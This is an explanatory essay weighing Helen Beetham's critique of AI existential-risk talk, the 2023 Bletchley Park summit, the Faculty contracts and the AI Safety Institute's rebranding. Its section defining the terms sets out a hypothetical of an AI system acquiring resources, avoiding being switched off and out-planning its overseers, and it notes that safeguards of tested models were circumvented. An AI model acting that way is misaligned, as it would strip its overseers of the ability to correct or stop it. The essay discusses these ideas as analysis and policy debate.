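# Helen Beetham on existential risk and AI safety

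## Who is Helen Beetham, and what dispute over AI risk did she join?

Helen Beetham is a British researcher and consultant in digital education, the study of how people teach and learn with computers. She writes "imperfect offerings", a newsletter about how generative AI affects universities, writing and work. People who follow the wider debate about AI tend to group her with the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, among critics who argue that talk of AI destroying humanity benefits the companies building it and distracts from the harm those companies already cause. Beetham's own remarks on the subject are mostly asides in texts about teaching.

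### A career in digital education

Beetham has spent her career around universities. According to the Berliner Gazette, she has played a leading role since 2004 in the programmes of Jisc, which provides digital services and advice to British universities and colleges. Universities in Britain and abroad widely use her Digital Capabilities framework, which sets out the skills staff and students need to work and study with digital technology. She edited *Rethinking Pedagogy for a Digital Age*, a standard text, with Rhona Sharpe, and has worked for the EU, UNICEF and UNESCO. She was affiliated with the University of Manchester when she gave the Oxford keynote *University learning in an age of ‘artificial intelligence’* (2024).

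Nearly thirty years in educational technology have made Beetham wary of its promises. She told Kimberly Nevala in Pondering AI's *The Nature of Learning with Helen Beetham* that she had rarely seen a claim to save teachers' time lead to anything except pressure to move more students through faster. She remembers the hopes people had for networked learning in the 1990s, and later the hype over MOOCs, the mass online courses of the 2010s. She thinks these approaches worked well for people who already had motivation and expertise, which most students are still acquiring.

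Beetham also questions the term artificial intelligence. In *How not to talk about AI in education* (2024), an article for a London School of Economics blog, she complained that the people who use the term never clearly define intelligence. The EU and OECD definition of AI covers rule-based programs, chatbots and much ordinary data processing, and one review of AI in education that she mentions included timetabling software. She prefers to call AI a "socio-technical project" rather than a specific technique. In this project, people since the 1950s have labelled certain computer outputs intelligent and promised to deliver more of them if given enough investment.

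In the same article, Beetham describes a chatbot through the human work that goes into it. Engineers train a model on billions of words, many of them in copyright. Data workers refine it, and engineers write standing instructions for how it should behave. A user's question then draws out text that matches some region of the training data. This last step is described loosely, since a model computes likely next words from numbers fixed in training rather than looking up passages. Beetham calls the output synthetic media, meaning text and images assembled from patterns in earlier text and images. She denies that a model is an author, or that it refers to anything beyond "the world of digital content".

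She also denies that there is any general problem-solving capacity that is autonomous, improves itself and carries over easily from one field to another. She was judging the systems of early 2024, but her denial matters for what follows because many arguments about AI catastrophe start from the prospect of roughly such a capacity.

By mid-2025 Beetham had gone further. She wrote in *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education* that many philosophers and computer scientists consider artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across the board, "impossible on principle", and she named six of them. The list does not support the claim very well. One of the six, François Chollet, doubts that bigger language models will achieve general intelligence, but he co-founded a company in 2025 to build it by another route. He objects to the current technique, which Beetham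 counts as a separate objection a few lines later.

Beetham also differs in temperament from people who worry about existential risk, who have to make forecasts. On a podcast of the We Are Open Co-op, she described herself as "nervous" of futurology and said she tends to look back and ask what the history of a term like "artificial intelligence" can teach.

### What the terms mean

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The usual argument that AI poses this risk starts from the fact that several companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. Developers train such a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing its aims line by line, so it may end up pursuing something they didn't want. Whatever it pursues, it will do better if it has more resources and if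 nobody switches it off, so a capable system has some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If it also plans and persuades better than its overseers do, they may not get a chance to correct their mistake.

People could also cause a disaster more directly, for instance by using a model's help to make a dangerous pathogen. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at about one in ten. This was his considered judgment, since such a probability can't be measured.

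In this dispute, AI safety means work to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from advanced AI. Its practitioners test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to make systems pursue the aims their makers intend. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

AI ethics covers bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and other effects of AI systems in use. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate for any of the programs was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women.

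AI safety research tends to start from what a system can do, while AI ethics research tends to start from what happens to the people the system affects. Some researchers do both kinds of work.

Beetham's sympathies are fairly clear from the law she praises. In *Whose ethics?*, a post that followed a talk on AI and ethics, she commended the EU's AI Act for treating AI in education as high-risk because of its lifelong consequences for learners. Providers of high-risk systems must assess risks, use good data, keep records, and ensure human oversight and accuracy. She overstated the law's reach, since it covers only particular educational uses, such as deciding admissions or evaluating students' work, and not every system in a classroom. Still, the example shows that the risks she has in mind include those from systems far less advanced than frontier models, such as a mediocre program that sorts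 applicants badly.

### The collision of 2023

The two camps had disagreed for years, mostly in front of specialists, before ChatGPT gave them a much larger audience. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Elon Musk. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humans.

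The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the risks of ever larger language models. Their term "stochastic parrot" describes a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper was already notorious because Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over it, though Google maintained that she had resigned.

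The four authors did not welcome the citation. In a reply published on 31 March, they objected to the letter's emphasis on imagined future minds and asked for rules on what companies were already doing. Both groups wanted governments to restrain the AI companies, but they disagreed about the reason, and therefore about which conduct the restraints should cover.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second document on 30 May. Its one sentence put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton had announced in early May that he was leaving Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

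Many people in AI ethics found those last signatures the most telling, because the executives were warning the world about the product they were racing to build. The suspicion of self-interest fits Hinton and Bengio less well, since neither was running a company that stood to gain from the warning, and Hinton had just given up his job at one.

The British government took up the safety camp's agenda. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit had many detractors, including Beetham, who published *AI and the privatisation of everything* that week. Its subtitle was about the UK's rebranding as a franchise of X, Musk's social network. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* later defended the summit.

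The dispute continued after the summit. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued that talk of general AI as inevitable gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already live with. Others took this side both before and after Beetham. She contributed a focus on the university, where somebody has to decide what to do about the industry's claims.

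### Where her views are to be found

Beetham does not appear to have written a treatise on existential risk. In *Information about one of the authors cited in the OLDaily newsletter*, Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator on educational technology, lists the posts of hers that he has cited in his newsletter. Their titles range from "Deepfake pedagogy" to "Labour in the middle layer", and none mentions existential risk. The list includes only posts that Downes chose to cite, so it is not conclusive, but her known talks and posts also suggest that she has not written such a treatise.

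The first of these after the summit was her December 2023 keynote to the winter summit of the Association for Learning Technology, a British professional body. She later recalled that a large part of it challenged the idea that individual teachers can act ethically with AI when their institutions give them no way to make an informed choice. She wanted universities to build open models together, or at least help build them. She answered questions from that audience in a follow-up post, *Whose ethics?*. Downes (2024) dates the post to 3 January 2024, but Beetham writes that the talk was "earlier this month", so she may have finished the post in the last days of December. The LSE article followed on 28 March 2024 and the Oxford keynote in June.

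In January 2025 she added a podcast, the *imperfect offerings podcast*, to the newsletter. Two episodes deal with the politics of AI, both with Audrey Watters, a critic and historian of educational technology. The first, from 3 February, is about eugenics and robber barons. The second, from 8 February, is about "AI state capture", and they recorded it as Musk's engineers were gaining access to US federal government data. The notes to the first episode link to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, described there as famous, and to a recent critique of it that Beetham had brought up. She seems to be an ally of Bender and Gebru who is still open to criticism of their paper.

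*How the right to education is undermined by AI* is Beetham's fullest statement of what she fears. She wrote it in response to a call from UNESCO, and it was published by 19 May 2025. She begins with risks and then moves to a section headed "Beyond risk: documented harms". The harms to learners she describes include bias and misinformation, dependence on chatbots, and the loss of trust in assessment. Outside the classroom, she covers data centres that strain power grids and water supplies, failing democracies, and AI in warfare that has targeted schools. Some of these harms are planetary in scale, but she does not list human extinction or loss of control over AI.

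Beetham's heading for what educators should do about AI is "repurpose, rebuild and refuse", so she does not ask them simply to avoid it. In *An agenda for repurposing AI in higher education*, Carrigan (2025) singled out as excellent her first recommendation, which involves small models using open data for local needs.

She published a few more posts in the summer of 2025, including one on "superintelligent research" and one on the British government's plans for AI in public services. After that the newsletter seems to have paused. In June 2026, Reletter's directory entry for *imperfect offerings* showed 52 issues, the latest from about August 2025. One interview, Vidal's *AI Can Fail You* for the education company Avallain, may be later and is again about learning and expertise.

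Beetham comes closest to the people who study existential risk, almost in passing, in *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education*, a post from mid-2025. She opens by wondering whether universities could reach some accommodation with AI and turn to "other, more existential issues", by which she means austerity, redundancies, crackdowns on student protest and the collapse of democratic norms. A few lines later she calls Ord an "AI fanaticist" and cites an essay of his on the limits of scaling as proof that even true believers have lost faith in making models bigger. She doesn't mention there the warning he is best known for.

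## Why does she say that talk of powerful AI serves the industry?

Beetham thinks the AI industry depends on the promise of a machine better than humans at everything. People who believe such a machine is coming will invest in it and tolerate the faults of today's products in the meantime. Her essays and lectures on education make this argument about the promise of powerful AI, but not about its danger. Critics of the industry often extend the argument to the danger, reasoning that anyone who warns of a machine able to end humanity also advertises its power. This extension follows easily enough from what Beetham writes, but it is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

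### The promise

In her LSE article, Beetham compares two quotations. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years off. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI, promised "technological supermen" in a 2023 manifesto. Beetham says both men offer "the prospect of an infinitely valuable technology". She doesn't spell out the implication, which is that if a technology would be worth almost anything, even a small chance of getting it seems to justify a huge investment, and a missed deadline is no reason to stop. Beetham doesn't draw the parallel, but some arguments for spending on existential risk use similar reasoning, since a total loss seems to justify great precautions even if it is unlikely.

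Her Oxford slides quote more of the *Life* interview, in which Minsky said that once the machine reached the human level, it would "educate itself with fantastic speed", and that a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Many arguments for existential risk include a runaway of this kind. Beetham puts the passage under the heading "The fantasy of 'artificial intelligence'", next to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by about 2029. The same *Life* article also had Minsky warning that people might never get control back from the computers, and might survive only as their pets. He later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. The slides omit the warning, although it would have helped her show that people have been making the promise and the threat together for half a century. The warning also complicates the argument about profit, because Minsky was a professor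 who lived on research grants and had no AI product to sell.

Beetham also cites failed forecasts. Another of her slides shows Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha's 1990 prediction that by 1999 nobody would think of owning a computer without Cyc, their vast store of hand-written common-sense rules. In her 2025 post, she tracks the dates given by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. By her account, he went from a "breakthrough" in late 2023 to superhuman AI "within a year" and then "postponed the rapture until 2029". These forecasts are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to think powerful AI will never arrive, since people also made bad predictions about flying machines for a long time before any existed.

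In the same post, Beetham explains why the promise can be profitable even if it is false. Investors, she argues, have bet on generative AI knowing that it won't make a profit until a large part of knowledge work runs through it. They therefore need universities and employers to reorganise around AI, and a vice-chancellor who does so because AI is "the future" helps the bet succeed. Meanwhile, the pursuit of general AI becomes the reason to put up with whatever AI does now.

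Beetham supports her point about investors with a remark about probability that is nearly backwards. She writes that Bayesian probability, unlike the frequentist kind taught in school, doesn't express the chance that something is true. In fact, a Bayesian probability is usually a degree of belief that something is true, while a frequentist one is how often an event happens over many trials. The mistake doesn't weaken her point about investors, but it would matter if she used the argument against estimates such as Ord's one in ten, which are Bayesian.

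Beetham comes closest to a general rule in a newsletter passage that Belshaw reproduced in *Taking seriously the noise and free-floating anxiety*. She wrote that when returns falter, "there will be another story", or a smarter version of the AI story, to keep capital moving towards the biggest platforms. Existential risk could be one of those stories, but she doesn't list it.

### Intelligence as a price put on people

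Beetham holds that AI is a project, and her account of its purpose goes back to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the 1820s and 1830s. Babbage pointed out that a manufacturer who splits a job into steps can buy only the skill each step needs, instead of paying a craftsman's wage for work a child could do. He thought this was true of mental work too. His example was a French project to compute mathematical tables, in which a few mathematicians chose the formulas and dozens of people who knew little beyond addition and subtraction did the sums.

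In *After Expertise*, an article for the Berliner Gazette, Beetham argues that language models do the same to graduates. The companies turn expert writing into training data, then pay people piecemeal to rank and correct the results. A few people at the top keep the title of "talent", while everyone else tends the machine. In *human intelligence*, she calls AI "the project of datafying everything else", meaning whatever lies between highly paid innovation and work that needs the human touch.

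The word "intelligence" matters to her because people have used it to rank others. In the LSE article she connects its history as a statistical measure with eugenics, segregation and campaigns of sterilisation. She is right about the connection, as American states sterilised tens of thousands of people in the twentieth century, and officials used intelligence tests to help choose them. But she goes too far in saying that the idea of one general ability, which each person has more or less of, lost its credibility decades ago. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, though they still argue about the cause and about how much the tests fail to measure.

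Beetham also finds it significant that researchers replaced the name "automata studies" with "artificial intelligence" at the start of the automation boom. She places the field's origins at Stanford, but the founding workshop took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. The correct history supports her argument better, because John McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues introduced the new name in a 1955 proposal that asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500.

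*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) covers much of the same history and connects it to the fear of catastrophe. Cave argues that people who equate intelligence with dominance will come to fear superintelligence. If the clever have always claimed the right to rule, a cleverer machine looks like the next ruler. Beetham would probably agree, though her essays don't make the connection. This is quite a plausible account of why the fear appeals to a certain kind of professional man, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. The argument for loss of control depends only on a system planning and persuading better than its overseers, whatever anyone calls that ability.

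### Ethics inside the company

Beetham uses the phrase "Schroedinger's ethics" for ethics that a company keeps inside its own black box. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, nobody can tell whether the cat is alive until they open the box. Similarly, a university that buys a chatbot cannot look inside it to check the supplier's assurances that it is safe.

Her best illustration comes from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers and Google withdrew the feature. In a post about the episode, she described three ways a company can steer a model. It can retrain the model, which is expensive. It can pay workers to reward better answers, which is slow and, by the workers' own accounts, exhausting. Or it can add hidden instructions to whatever the user types, which she thought Google had done. These instructions are cheap, and the company can change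 them overnight in response to political pressure, the market or a new chief executive's whims. Downes thought her description of them was the most useful part of the post.

A later incident supported her argument. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company then began publishing the instructions, so outsiders can now read them, but they still can't see most of the training.

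Beetham wants universities to help build models partly because they could not otherwise verify that the systems they use meet the EU's requirements. Her complaint is about bias, data and accountability, but one could extend it to existential risk and argue that a company that warns of catastrophe, then offers its own safety team as the remedy, is also asking for trust that outsiders can't verify. Many AI safety researchers make this argument and want outside inspectors for the same reason.

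The Gemini post also complicates the interest claim, because Beetham describes safety there as a cost that companies would like to shed. Talking about danger may still be good for business, even if paying people to reduce it is apparently less so. Companies dismissed the people who raised ethical risks before the boom, she writes, then slimmed down the remaining ethics teams as sales took off. Microsoft did disband one such team in early 2023. Companies have also cut safety work aimed at more powerful AI. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman systems, in May 2024, and its departing co-leader Jan Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

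### The people she names, and Downes's objections

Beetham is rude about powerful men, and often uses their own words against them. She quotes Peter Thiel, the investor, calling technology "an incredible alternative to politics", and Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, calling AI a weapon that lets you win. In the Gemini post, she says Musk marketed Grok on its lack of guardrails and then led the attack on Google. She criticises Andreessen in one essay but cites him in another on AI laboratories hiring doctors and lawyers to write out answers by hand, adding that he "should know".

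Beetham's Berliner Gazette article mentions Geoffrey Hinton in only one line, about his 2016 prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. She rightly calls this a vast over-estimation, but the article doesn't discuss his later warnings about human extinction or his departure from Google. Similarly, her 2025 post covers Altman's promises but not his warnings.

Beetham seems to have written nothing substantial about Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the risk famous. The same is true of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per pound, and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. In a paper from the University of Antwerp, Gleiberman describes effective altruism as an "ideological and interest-driven project" that steers AI policy, and links its agenda to the financial interests of its main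 funders. Beetham doesn't make this argument, and readers who attribute it to her are probably thinking of what her allies say.

Stephen Downes has followed Beetham's work closely and disagrees with a good deal of it. He shares her dislike of treating intelligence as a simple measurable quantity, but he saw her post on human intelligence as a long list of the prejudices of the people building AI. He wanted more recommendations and less "we don't like these people". That criticism may be fair to the post, but it is less fair to the rest of her work. The Berliner Gazette article ends with four proposals for universities, including keeping some teaching and scholarship free of generative systems. The list that Carrigan praised includes teaching activities meant to find AI's breaking points. She also wrote in the Gemini post that the personal views of tech leaders probably matter less than the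 politics that follows from their platforms. The objection does hold on catastrophe, because Beetham offers no view of what anyone should do if a future system turned out to be dangerous in the way Hinton fears.

Downes also made a more fundamental objection to Beetham's suggestion that AI "in its current, (de)generative, hyper-capitalistic guise" is hostile to human flourishing. Hyper-capitalism might well be hostile, Downes argued, but AI itself was neutral, and the two had no necessary connection. Beetham partly concedes this by recommending small models in public or community ownership. She could also answer that she is attacking the project, and that people only encounter the technique with an owner and a purpose.

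That answer works for most of her subjects, but not for loss of control, which is a worry about the technique. A powerful system with the wrong aims would be just as dangerous if a university consortium owned it instead of OpenAI. Changing the owner would remove the profit motive and perhaps some of the haste, but not the technical problem.

### Do the warnings pay?

There is good evidence that fear of AI has helped the companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI drew worldwide coverage by withholding its full GPT-2 model over concerns about misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

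The companies also stood to gain from some kinds of regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Established firms could afford licensing more easily than newcomers. *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had been lobbying the EU to lighten the AI Act's burden on general-purpose systems. OpenAI was therefore asking for rules on future systems while resisting rules on its current ones, which largely fits Beetham's argument.

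In 2024, California's legislature responded to such warnings by passing SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face lawsuits if they neglected these duties and the model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it regulated models by size and ignored whether anyone was using them for sensitive decisions. Beetham's allies might have made the same objection, and the veto gave most of the industry the result it wanted.

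A defender of the interest claim can say that companies may like vague warnings and dislike binding laws without contradiction. That seems right, but it narrows the claim. Talk of powerful AI would then benefit companies only as long as governments do little about it, and the people who push hardest for action on existential risk would be the industry's opponents.

People who want opposite things can claim that talk of powerful AI serves the industry, so the claim can't by itself tell anyone how much to regulate. In his manifesto, which Beetham quotes as an example of industry hype, Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemy's ideas. A few months earlier, he had published his own version of the claim, accusing AI executives of stoking fear so that regulation would protect them from competitors. He concluded that governments should leave AI companies alone.

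The warnings have since become a legal liability. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The suit may fail, and it can't show that the warnings brought no benefit in 2023. But an executive who said his product might cause extinction purely to impress investors would have been taking a legal risk.

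### The capacity she said did not exist

In March 2024, Beetham denied that AI had any general, autonomous problem-solving capacity, which was reasonable at the time. In her 2025 post, she added that even believers admitted more scale wouldn't help. Neither statement has held up well. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model that month, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem.

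Mathematics might be a special case, so paid office work is a better test of generality. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

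Parts of her denial still hold. The agents still fail on more than half of those projects. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models and found that none met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task. The evidence on self-improvement conflicts, even within one company. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt (October 2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

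Companies can profit from talk of powerful AI whether or not the AI is powerful, and they would presumably profit more if it is. But Beetham's version of the argument relied heavily on denying that it is. If powerful AI is a fantasy, then anyone who keeps talking about it is either fooled or selling something, and self-interest becomes the obvious explanation. Once general systems can prove theorems and complete a fair share of paid projects, it is also possible that some of the people giving the warnings have looked at the systems and are worried. Telling who is worried and who is selling takes evidence about each person, and Beetham's essays supply very little of it.

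## What did she make of the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

Beetham responded to the summit mainly by writing about Faculty, a government contractor. In the week that Rishi Sunak hosted talks on the dangers of AI, his government was paying Faculty to help bring AI into schools. Beetham noticed that the company also sold its services to the military and the police, and concluded that official talk of safe AI greatly benefits such companies and the security agencies that hire them. Her evidence about Faculty is fairly good, but it does little to explain why the summit took place.

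### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Sunak held the summit in the country house where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes in the Second World War. According to *The UK AI Safety Summit* (Tasioulas, Thomaz and colleagues, 2023), it aimed to consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and discuss how countries could reduce them together. The guests included then US vice-president Kamala Harris, a Chinese vice-minister, Musk, Altman and Bengio.

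On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but not extinction. It created no legal duties. The signatories agreed to identify the frontier risks they all worried about, study them together and write their own policies in response. They also promised to support an international network of scientists. *After the Summit* (2023) cited this promise as a sign that the event had achieved more than a few days of headlines.

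In the declaration, governments did acknowledge "significant risks, including in those domains of daily life". City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be* quoted this line and called for more public involvement. The governments named human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection as matters that needed attention, but mostly left them to existing international bodies and kept their own joint agenda for frontier AI.

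The first day's discussions had a similar balance. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables, three of which dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. A fourth covered effects on society, including disrupted elections, bias, crime and global inequality. The rest were about what companies, governments and scientists should do. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) considers what the summit means for public bodies that buy AI, a concern close to Beetham's own, and notes how narrowly the organisers had targeted the event.

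On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test powerful models before release. Sunak had just announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing in Britain. The companies' promise was voluntary, and Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate. This gives some support to the claim that the industry gained from the summit, since its leaders appeared beside heads of government as responsible partners and faced no new law. In reactions collected by the University of Oxford (2023), Ana Valdivia, a lecturer in AI and government, thought the roundtable summaries strongly supported regulation in Britain.

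The summit's main scientific product was an international report on AI safety, which about a hundred experts prepared under Bengio and published in January 2025. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) praises it as the first authoritative account of the risks with input from so many governments. The experts covered bias, privacy, lost jobs, environmental damage and fake content that harms individuals, as well as weapons and loss of control. Present harms therefore featured more prominently in the report than in the summit's declaration.

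### Faculty and the schools hackathon

Faculty is a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies. The Department for Education hired it under a £350,000 contract for a hackathon on 30 and 31 October 2023, the two days before the summit. Teachers and AI specialists at the hackathon tried out uses for AI in schools. When Beetham followed a link offering education leaders an AI strategy, it took her to a page of services for the military and law enforcement.

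Beetham wrote about Faculty in late 2023, in a newsletter section headed "Safer AI: round two". In her podcast notes in February 2025, she linked to what she called her original post on the company and promised a new one.

A later Faculty AI page for the same kind of customer, *National Security & Law Enforcement*, has the slogan "Smarter systems, safer society". A company can use the word "safety" both for detecting threats with AI, which this page is selling, and for protecting people from AI itself, which was the concern at Bletchley Park.

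In *Marking the Government's homework on public sector AI*, a post from about August 2025, Beetham based an argument on this ambiguity. She wrote that keeping data secure means keeping it away from anyone who might use it to hurt the people it describes. Security systems, however, use such data to detain people, turn them back at borders or target them for violent death. Somebody has to decide which people the state will protect and which it will pursue, and she thinks the state should not hand those decisions to algorithms or to private companies that nobody can hold to account. She argues that security agencies and the firms that handle public data gain from the confusion between the two meanings of security, while the people the data describes carry the risk.

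Neither the contract nor the link is evidence of Sunak's motives. The contract does show that the government was promoting AI in schools in the same week that it was warning the world about AI, and the link shows that Faculty wanted both headteachers and soldiers as customers, or at least that it made a careless mistake on its website. But the education department placed the contract, while the technology department organised the summit, and lesson-planning software has very little to do with loss of control. Consultancies also often sell to several parts of government at once.

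Beetham mentions in her 2025 post that Faculty also won a contract to test models for the AI Safety Institute, so a company that sells AI was earning money from checking whether AI is safe. She says that Faculty was the only contender and that its work on security and border control helped it win, but she offers little evidence for either claim. She also says that Faculty has partnerships to develop AI for autonomous weapons. *The Guardian* had reported in January 2025 that Faculty had experience putting AI on military drones, but the company would not say whether any of the drones could use lethal force.

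This is a real conflict of interest and a good reason to ask who tests the models and who pays the testers, but it has no bearing on the test results.

Faculty's work for schools grew in 2024. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* describes a collection of curriculum documents and anonymised pupil assessments, which developers can use to build tools for marking and lesson planning. Beetham argues that the department gave Faculty control of this data on the basis of a marking tool that didn't exist. By her account, the company had only tried to generate feedback on a few synthesised examples of student work.

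The project did use real children's work at some stage. A Schools Week article objects that parents signed away their children's writing so that Faculty could build its trial model. It adds that a report on the project advised telling parents and schools that nobody could guarantee the removal of all identifying details. This makes Beetham's concern about data more serious, but it also casts some doubt on her claim that Faculty had never even tried to mark anyone's homework.

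The education contracts are probably her best evidence. The same department followed a £350,000 contract with one worth more than eight times as much, which put the company in charge of data about children. This is a strong criticism of how the British government buys AI, and it doesn't depend on the summit.

### How others judged the summit

Several critics reached similar conclusions without looking at contracts. Three weeks before the summit, Coldicutt (2023) wrote in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* that AI safety is mainly a matter of power and influence, though people often present it as a technical puzzle. She invited readers to a London forum on 31 October where civil society groups could discuss what kind of society AI should support. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity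 because the people most affected by AI had so little say in it.

Coldicutt was asking for a wider range of people to be involved. Beetham seems less hopeful that this would help, because she thinks the important decisions happen in procurement, where a department picks a supplier and becomes dependent on it. She later described her essay from the week of the summit, *AI and the privatisation of everything*, as being about the danger of this dependence. Its subtitle about Britain as a franchise of X presumably refers to Sunak's interview with Musk on the evening the summit ended, which was shown on X.

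The article from the Blavatnik School of Government, published a week after the summit, defends it by comparison with the internet. It argues that engineers designed the internet without security in mind, that governments never met early on to discuss what might go wrong, and that Bletchley Park was a chance to avoid repeating the mistake. The article acknowledges that the summit was good for Britain and a coup for Sunak, but finds nothing suspicious in the hosts benefiting from a worthwhile meeting. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a benefit as proof of bad faith, but a weaker one to Beetham, whose complaint is about private companies and public money.

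Another contributor to the University of Oxford's collection shared views with both camps. This person worried about disinformation, bias in public services, cyber-attacks and easier access to biochemical weapons, but did not put killer robots at the top of the list and thought hype was harmful. Like Beetham, the contributor wanted to stop the tech giants from capturing the discussion, but still thought Sunak deserved credit for a good start.

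Beetham and the delegates did agree that people should not hand some decisions to an AI system. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that delegates resolved to define a set of such decisions. Beetham has candidates for that set, such as whom to detain and whom to target. She would presumably add that who owns the system also matters.

### From safety to security

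On 14 February 2025 the British government, by then under Labour, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that models were now performing at PhD level on questions in chemistry and biology, and that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. He announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's scientists. The government also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

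Beetham called this an "Orwellian rebranding", a move from monitoring the risks of AI to using AI for surveillance and war. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) also took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military use of frontier models. It warned that such models can themselves endanger national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses.

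Beetham is right that something changed, since governments at Bletchley Park had at least listed bias among their concerns and the British institute had now explicitly set it aside. But her summary doesn't describe the institute's work very well, and it fits the government's wider defence spending better. The institute tests whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which is different from using the model as a weapon. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

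She also hints that the rebranding was prompted by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who visited the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on 12 February to discuss regulation. She points out that the rebranding came two days later, but officials are unlikely to have planned a new name, remit and defence partnership in that time. Beetham adds that the American government abolished its own safety institute as "too woke", but it actually renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

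These name changes complicate the claim that talk of AI safety serves the industry, because by Beetham's account ministers stopped using the word "safety" as they grew closer to the companies. In the same post she lists safety and sustainability among the research topics that don't centre the industry's interests and so deserve time on public supercomputers. She seems to object to safety as a slogan for selling services to the state, but not to independent research on what could go wrong.

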